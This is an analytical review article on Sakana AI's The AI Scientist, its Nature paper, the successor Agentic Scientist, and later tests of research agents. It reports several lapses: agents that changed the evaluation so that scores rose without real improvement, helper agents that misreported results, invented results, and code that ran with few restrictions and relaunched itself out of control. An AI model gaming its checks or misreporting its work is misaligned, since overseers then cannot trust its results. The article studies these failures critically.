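Besides presenting their own graphs, Lu and colleagues argue that once a machine learning method begins to work, even badly, it often becomes surprisingly capable within a few years as computing power, data and models improve. They also cite a finding by METR, an AI evaluation group, that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length would have nearly quadrupled between the workshop's deadline in February 2025 and the *Nature* paper's publication. The team expects this trend to remove many of the problems with implementing and debugging experiments.

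This part of the argument is fairly convincing. Many of the system's failures came from models that couldn't write working code, and later models write much better code. The reviewer's leniency doesn't undermine the trend, because scoring every paper too high by the same amount can't make newer models look better than older ones. Only a bias that favours newer models, such as higher scores for polish, could do that.

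The argument is weaker when applied to honesty and judgement. Lu and colleagues say that some weaknesses, including overconfident false statements, have been surprisingly hard to fix. They accept that these weaknesses could persist and keep people from trusting the system's output. They are also unsure whether AI can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps in science.

In its announcement of the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI less carefully called the first graph "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computing power, often across several orders of magnitude. A line through 13 averages that explains half of the variation is a much looser relationship, and developers can't scale calendar time.

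### Which models wrote the workshop paper?

According to the published methods, the template-free system uses four main models: OpenAI's o3 for generating ideas and critiquing code, Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code, GPT-4o for examining plots, and o4-mini for reviewing. These may not be the models that produced the paper that passed at the workshop.

The supplement lists exact versions of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 16 April and 14 May 2025. Neither could have been used for the workshop submissions, which were due on 6 February. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the report that introduced the template-free system, is dated 10 April, also before either model came out.

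The supplement lists two models for writing code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. By elimination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the system's original coding model, wrote the code for the workshop papers. GPT-4o was already available and appears in both set-ups. The o3 code critic must have been added later, so it could not have caught the overlapping data or the misplaced penalty in the successful paper.

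Human reviewers at the workshop approved a paper by a weaker version of the system than the one in *Nature*, which helps the team's case. But only the Automated Reviewer judged papers by the newer models, so nobody outside the team has reviewed a paper by the published configuration as part of this study.

### From "the first" to "an example"

The team also posted a preprint of the *Nature* paper. The two texts are nearly the same, but the claims to be first are missing from the printed one:

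| Preprint | *Nature* |
|---|---|
| "the first pipeline to achieve this vision" | "a pipeline that achieves the vision" |
| "marking the first instance of a fully AI-generated paper" passing peer review | "providing an example" of one |
| "the strongest demonstration to date" of automating science | "a pipeline for automating the entire scientific process" |
| "the first AI-authored manuscript to pass peer review" | "an AI-authored manuscript that passed peer review" |

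Other strong claims appear in both versions, which describe the work as a potential paradigm shift, claim that better models strongly imply a better system, and end with "the dawn of a new era". Both abstracts also include the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, so *Nature* didn't add that caveat at the last stage.

Ordinary copy-editing may partly explain the changes, since the printed text also replaces "novel" with "new" in several places where priority is not at issue. Still, who was first was in dispute. In April 2025, Buntz (2025) reported in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl...* that Autoscience had three acceptances from four submissions to ICLR 2025 workshops. Intology later claimed that its Zochi system had passed review for the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, which are far harder to get into than a workshop, although people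 checked the results and handled the correspondence with reviewers.

The safer wording, "an example", has not spread beyond the journal. Sakana AI still wrote of "the first fully AI-generated paper" to pass rigorous human review, and in July 2026 the Vector Institute called it the "first instance".

### What peer review changed

*Nature* names three of the paper's referees, Lu Chen, Julian Togelius and Kai Yu, and makes the reviewer reports available with the article. In an editorial reprinted in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), the journal's editors write that peer review led the paper to describe the system's weaknesses more fully than the 2024 preprint did, cover more ethical issues and, because people helped to filter the outputs, tone down the claim to have automated the whole research process.

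The first two changes are easy to see. The supplement discusses limitations and risks at length, and the main text includes a section on them. The third change is more modest than the editorial implies. Lu and colleagues state that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage", but the abstract doesn't mention the filtering and still describes a pipeline that automates "the entire scientific process end to end".

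The preprint of the *Nature* paper can't show everything the referees asked for, because it already includes revisions made after submission. One of its experiments is dated 3 August 2025, almost four weeks after *Nature* received the manuscript. Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has raised concerns about what such systems mean for the future role of human researchers, according to NYU's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*.

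### The limitations the team reports

In the main text, Lu and colleagues write that the system can't yet meet the standard of top conferences, or even consistently meet that of workshops. Besides the coding errors and hallucinations already described, they list duplicated figures and naive or underdeveloped ideas.

In the supplement, Lu and colleagues separate problems that they expect better models to solve from two that they think scaling alone won't solve. The first is creativity, because the system combines known concepts and tries variations on a theme but shows no hint of a truly surprising hypothesis that could change a field. The second is scientific taste, or knowing whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. After watching the system work, they concluded that it lacks this judgement. In the workshop paper, for example, it didn't investigate the perfect score obtained with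 attention.

Lu and colleagues do offer one piece of evidence, which they call anecdotal, that the system can be creative. It proposed an idea very similar to one that a human team, DeMoss and colleagues, later published in *Physica D* (2025). The human team carried the idea out better, and other researchers praised its paper. The similarity is encouraging but not very surprising, since the first system's main runs alone generated about 600 ideas.

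Lu and colleagues also describe some alarming behaviour in code that ran with few restrictions. In one run, the system wrote a program that kept relaunching itself, so the number of running processes grew out of control. In another, it saved a copy of its network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The same freedom occasionally helped, as when the system found and fixed an error in one of the team's templates that had failed to create an output folder. They repeat their earlier advice to run the system in a sandbox.

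The team also worries about floods of automated submissions, inflated publication records, stolen credit and lost jobs for scientists. It warns that a system with access to an automated laboratory could create a dangerous substance by accident. As a partial safeguard, the team watermarks the system's papers, but anyone who wants to hide a paper's origin can remove the watermark by changing the public code.

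### How journalists and researchers received it

*Nature* published its editorial on 25 March 2026, the same day as the paper (Shimabukuro, 2026). The editors called the workshop paper's result "unusually underwhelming" and said they had published the work because people need to know how such systems operate and where they fail.

Most of the editorial is about institutions. The editors worried about automated "P hacking", which means trying many analyses until one looks statistically significant. The template-free system chose experiments by their test scores, which is close to P hacking, though nothing suggests that the team intended it. The editors also pointed out that a paper has traditionally been rough evidence of effort, that AI removes this evidence, and that nobody has worked out how hiring and promotion should adjust. Junior scientists could lose tasks that they need for training.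 In an excerpt in Information for Practice's *AI scientists are changing research*, the editors reply to people who compare AI to a calculator that nobody had to worry about a calculator being wrong.

The journal's news team covered the work separately. Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist* reproduces quotations from Clune and Jevin West. Clune claimed that his group was the first to show that AI could carry out the entire process behind a paper. West called the work "a remarkable technological achievement" but warned that journals could face a flood of papers with modest originality.

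Outside experts were less enthusiastic in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no real novelty in the approach. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. Her comparison is fair, and if anything generous to the system, since the team picked its three papers from 37 drafts.

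Liakata's criticism is also partly valid, because the system combines tree search, coding assistants and existing models instead of introducing a new kind of AI. But the combination matters even without a new component. The team's main contribution was to connect the parts and see what the system produced.

Clune defended the papers only mildly, calling them "okay but not great". He liked some of the ideas but thought the logic and writing didn't fit together well.

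Speed and cost impressed people more. Clune estimated that the system had produced its passable paper within 15 hours for about $140. Schneider said a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. The comparison favors the system, because the student spends much of that time learning and the $140 seems to cover only one successful attempt. The team made 30 attempts at experiments to get its three submissions. If each had cost $140, the total would have been $4,200, not counting the hours researchers spent reading drafts. The $140 is also well above the roughly $25 that users of the public code had estimated.

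Even so, $140 is cheap enough to cause trouble for conferences. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expected AI-written papers to make things "much worse". Sui said that the main conference bans purely AI-written submissions and requires authors to disclose how they used AI, but that organisers usually can't detect AI use reliably. Aaron Schein, an organiser of the ICBINB workshop, doubted anyone could stop people from generating such papers.

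Clune agreed about the short term, predicting "a lot of slop and garbage" that reviewers would have to deal with. In the longer term, he predicts that AI will become far better at science than people, who would mostly curate its discoveries. Liakata, by contrast, expects people to keep examining the work and contributing to it.

### Would it work in the natural sciences?

Clune's prediction depends on moving beyond machine learning. Lu and colleagues believe that the same approach could work wherever a system can run experiments automatically, or have people run them, and get the data back. Their example is automated chemistry laboratories. UBC Computer Science reports that Clune also imagines "entire scientific communities of AI agents" that build on one another's discoveries.

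Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They accept that AI is already useful as a collaborator, and that it can work more independently in mathematics, where a proof checker finds errors within seconds. But they object to full autonomy in the natural sciences, where finding out that an idea is wrong is slow and expensive. For example, simulating a new battery material can take hours and gives only a rough guide to its stability. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

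Bisht and colleagues also argue that language models lack the right knowledge. Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, or the small adjustments that make a laboratory procedure work, so a model trained on papers doesn't learn them. Training models to give answers that people like also pushes them towards the consensus. When Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers scientific questions from two fields, the models converged on similar hypotheses. Lu and colleagues had similarly noticed that, in machine learning, different runs of The AI Scientist often produced very similar ideas.

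Some of the evidence that Bisht and colleagues cite counts against their argument. In one study of AI agents for science, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. They use this to argue that better scaffolds won't fix the problem, but it also supports Lu and colleagues' view that better models will help. In another study, a program trained on unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new compounds. This suggests that the missing knowledge is absent from the available data, and that laboratories could supply it by keeping and sharing records of their failed experiments.

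The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Bisht and colleagues argue that autonomous AI scientists need different training and better ways to learn from experiments, not that they are impossible. Lu and colleagues make their prediction conditional on experiments that a system can run and get data from. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the remaining difficulty will go away as models improve.

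Other groups are already trying to apply AI scientists to biology. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026), a roundup of AI in the life sciences, reports that *Nature* published three papers on AI scientists in one week of May 2026, along with an editorial and a critical comment piece. These are different systems, so their success wouldn't show that The AI Scientist can do biology.

The record so far partly supports the sceptics. In machine learning, The AI Scientist can rerun an experiment within the hour at little cost, which is about as good as feedback gets outside mathematics. Yet it tested a network on questions from the network's own training data and misread a perfect score. An automated laboratory would give it more data, but someone would still have to notice when the data contradict the paper.

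## The October 2026 successor and newer tests of research agents

On 15 October 2026, less than seven months after the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI released a successor called The Agentic Scientist. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people can steer or leave to work alone. The system's public code is in a repository named AI-Scientist-v3. Three of the paper's five authors (Lange, Yamada and Ha) also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

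The new system relies on coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which let a foundation model read files, edit code and run commands over many steps without help. The template-free system prompted a model for one program at a time and ran the code itself, while the new scaffold assigns whole tasks to the agents and mostly organises and checks their work.

### From a task to a paper

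Each project starts from a task specification that contains a working program to improve, an evaluation program that scores each new version, and rules for what counts as a valid entry. The specification can also include a second evaluation program for use after the search ends.

A person can write the specification, or an agent can draft it from a short brief. Agent drafting works for simple tasks such as circle packing but can fail on larger ones, and people prepared the five tasks in the main comparison by hand. The successor therefore often needs something close to the templates that the second system had removed.

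Several workers then explore ideas in parallel, under a controller that manages them and enforces the checks. Each worker repeats a cycle with two agents:

1. An ideation agent reads the task and the earlier results, but can't run or change anything. It writes a hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong, a plan, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the experiment has to meet.
2. The scaffold rejects the plan if parts are missing.
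3. An execution agent writes the code, runs it within a fixed budget and checks it against the rubric.
4. The worker shares its conclusions with the other workers.

Each worker builds on its own best program so far, whereas the tree search chose which experiments in a single tree to extend. The highest-scoring program overall advances to the next phase, where agents plan baselines and ablation studies. Other agents analyse the finished program without retraining it.

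The writing agent must supply a map linking each claim in the paper to the file it came from. The scaffold checks the links, and a separate audit agent compares the paper's numbers and conclusions with the data. If either finds a problem, the writing agent revises the draft.

### Old faults and new checks

Lange and colleagues cite both the Siegen test of the first system and the Carnegie Mellon audit of the second. Several of the new checks address faults that those studies found:

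| Earlier fault | Change in The Agentic Scientist | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments by their test scores | Agent-drafted tasks must use separate data for the search and the final evaluation | The final evaluation is optional |
| Easy datasets and unrequested measures | The task fixes the data and the score | Whoever writes the task can still choose badly |
| Code that doesn't match the method | The rubric lists what the code must do | The rubric can leave something out |
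| Invented or misreported results | The claim map and the audit agent | The auditor is another language model |

It also seems that a program can win the search while failing some of the rubric's criteria, because a program becomes a worker's best if the evaluation program marks it as correct and gives it a higher score.

An experiment on training a language model to solve maths problems shows how a rubric can fail. The system, using Claude Opus 4.7, raised accuracy on held-out problems from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mainly by combining known techniques. But in two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent changed the test as well as the training. It let the maths model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, which raises the score without improving the training method.

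Neither the evaluation program nor the rubric detected this, because nobody had specified that the test must stay the same. Lange and colleagues found it by reading the programs afterwards. They concluded that people still have to inspect results that pass every check.

Unlike both earlier systems, The Agentic Scientist does no explicit literature search until it writes the paper, though its agents often look things up on the web anyway. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures captures novelty, a main source of complaints about the first system. They also want a more reliable way to build strong baselines from published work.

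### The Error Diffusion paper

The best-known result from the new system is a paper it produced with people. It is about Error Diffusion, a neural network training method that Isamu Kaneko described on a web page around 2000. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk.

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers to calculate each weight's contribution to it. Instead, Error Diffusion broadcasts one error signal to the whole network. Each connection changes according to that signal and the activity of the two neurons it joins, which is closer to how a brain might learn. The original method could only sort things into two classes.

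Researchers chose the topic, the benchmarks and the starting rubric. The system then found a way to handle more than two classes, along with several changes that made training more stable. It reached 96.7% accuracy on the MNIST digits and 61.7% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 result is well below what backpropagation achieves, but the aim was to see how far the older method could go. The researchers then moved the code to simulated robots and a video game, where the system adapted it further.

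The rubric mattered a great deal here. In a side experiment on MNIST, the team gave the system three versions of it:

| Rubric | Best validation accuracy | Did the code implement Error Diffusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Loose, with no ban on backpropagation | 96.9% | No |
| Intermediate, with an explicit ban | 97.6% | Yes |
| Strict, with detailed rules | 97.1% | The search stayed close to the original method |

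All three accuracy scores look fine, so anyone reading only those would have missed that the first version tested the wrong method. The misplaced penalty in the 2025 workshop paper was the same kind of mistake, which a person who knew what to forbid could prevent.

Before submission, the researchers checked the code, results and references. They removed citations that did not support the text and added missing ones, including the original source for Error Diffusion. They also added statistical analyses and corrected exaggerated claims. The draft said that the new method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation on the robot tasks, and they changed this to "on par".

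In total they inserted 664 words, or 17.5% of the draft's length, and deleted 405. After the reviews they inserted another 1,329 and deleted 630. Lange and colleagues describe the edits before acceptance as limited. The word counts support that description of the changes to the text, but they don't measure the work of choosing the question, setting the rules and checking the code.

The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The result goes beyond the 2025 workshop test in that ALIFE is a full conference. The workshop papers, however, were unedited output, while people steered and corrected this paper and take responsibility for it. The ALIFE result is good evidence that the system can help researchers, but it doesn't show much about what the system could get accepted alone.

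### Seventy papers and a familiar grader

To compare models, the team ran the system on five machine learning tasks with 14 combinations of foundation model and coding agent, which produced 70 papers. The Automated Reviewer, again running on o4-mini, graded them. Papers by newer models tended to score higher, as in the *Nature* paper, and the trend was clearer for Claude models than for GPT models. Using a different coding agent with the same model made little difference to the scores.

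Unlike the *Nature* paper, this comparison had a measured result for every program on its task, so the team could check whether better results went with better reviews. They did on four of the five tasks. After the team ranked both measures within each task, the correlation was 0.44, so one ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

That is mildly reassuring about the Automated Reviewer, but a stronger model may also write more smoothly, so both measures could rise together even if the reviewer scored only the prose. Comparing several papers by the same model on the same task would help to separate the quality of the research from the quality of the writing.

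Some papers with modest findings also received high review scores. For a task on learned optimisers, which are programs that train other networks, the method in the best-reviewed paper performed near chance on the final test dataset. In the best-reviewed paper on tables of data, balanced accuracy rose from 0.606 to 0.778, but ordinary accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.766.

Lange and colleagues also cite a 2026 study called MLReplicate, in which experts reviewed ten AI-written papers that an automated review process had accepted. In 59% of their reviews, the experts flagged invented or unsupported claims.

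### Two findings from unsteered runs

In one case study, the system worked on Doc-to-LoRA, a method that some of the same researchers had published. Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into a small set of changes to a language model's weights, called an adapter, so the model can answer questions without the document in its prompt. It splits a long document into chunks, makes one adapter for each and merges them, but the merged adapters can mix up facts from different chunks.

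The task was to retrieve one of up to four made-up facts hidden in a long text. The system tried redesigning the part that makes the adapters, changing the training, and merging the adapters more cleverly, but none of these raised accuracy above 51.7%. It then used the question to decide which chunk's adapter should have the most influence, and accuracy rose to 90.8%. Two further changes to how it handled the text raised accuracy to 98.0%.

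This is a better piece of research than anything in the workshop papers. It compares rival explanations for a failure and finds one that makes a large difference. Luck in choosing a winner can't explain a jump of 39 points, even though the reported accuracy appears to be the same score that guided the search. The artificial test is a more serious limit. One of the two later changes splits the text so that no hidden fact is cut in half, which is easier when all the facts have the same form. Lange and colleagues leave tests on more realistic documents to future work.

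In the other case study, the system designed an optimiser, a program that finds good settings by trying many variations and moving towards the better ones. According to the abstract, it "matches or exceeds" CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, on five of seven simulated robot tasks that the search had not used. The table gives average scores over 16 random seeds, where higher is better. The last column gives each difference divided by its approximate standard error, and values between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

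| Task | CMA-ES | New optimiser | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −17.0 | −9.2 | +7.6 |
| Humanoid | 4,369 | 4,683 | +1.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,700 | 1,770 | +1.1 |
| Fetch | 9.89 | 9.90 | +0.1 |
| UR5e | 16.20 | 16.04 | −0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,705 | 3,449 | −2.3 |
| Hopper | 1,464 | 861 | −11.2 |

Of the seven tasks, the new optimiser is clearly better on one, clearly worse on another, and probably worse on HalfCheetah. The other four are too close to call. "Five of seven" is accurate if UR5e counts as a match, but "about as good overall, with large differences on two tasks" would be a fairer summary. The test is sound because the team ran it after the search had finished, on new tasks and with many seeds.

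The abstract also says that reliable autonomy depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The evidence for this is thin. In the maths experiment, letting workers share what they had learned sped up the search, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. Using four workers instead of two did not help.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

The *Nature* paper predicted that better models would remove many of the system's problems. One way to examine this is to give newer models an open research question and have experts judge the result, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (10 August 2026). In their "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on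 the same problem.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data differs too much from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for API fees, and credits for renting chips. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold.

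The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow, although they thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves, apart from a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. About half of the first system's experiments failed when it used GPT-4o in 2024. The scaffolds and tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the earlier failure rate was probably due to the models of the time.

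Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Two papers are too few to show how often misrepresentation occurs, but the finding is encouraging compared with the second system's invented results in MLR-Bench.

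The agent's main weakness was judgement. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws while the agents were working. The agents' own review step never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The successful 2025 workshop paper had narrowed in a similar way. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

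Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, and it again ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. These failures were therefore not specific to one model or scaffold.

The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic restricts its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results describe the models of mid-2026.

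It is also not a test of The AI Scientist, because the agents used a different scaffold, got their questions from people, and had to meet the standard of a main conference. The 2025 workshop paper might well have received the same grades. A failure here shows that newer models alone did not fix poor judgement, but it does not show how the published system would perform with those models.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

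OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November, looks at the agents that the company's own researchers use. Its best-known figures are estimates of how often an agent completes a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them for two lengths of task:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
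|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. This fits the *Nature* team's forecast that agents would handle increasingly long tasks. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds. If monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate would go from

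0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36% to 0.4 × 79% + 0.6 × 25% ≈ 47%

without any improvement in the agents. A shift like this could explain part of the reported rise, though probably not all of it.

A research paper also requires many such tasks in a row. If a project needed five of them and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would finish all five unaided only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). That estimate is too low for a system that can retry failed steps, as every version of The AI Scientist can. But retrying only helps if the system detects the failure, and the worst faults in the published system were ones its checks missed.

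OpenAI's figures are even further from a test of The AI Scientist than the shadow evaluations. They cover OpenAI's own agents working on parts of projects that its researchers had chosen. An agent can succeed at such a task without having an original idea or judging whether a finding is worth publishing.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews from the report in which researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.
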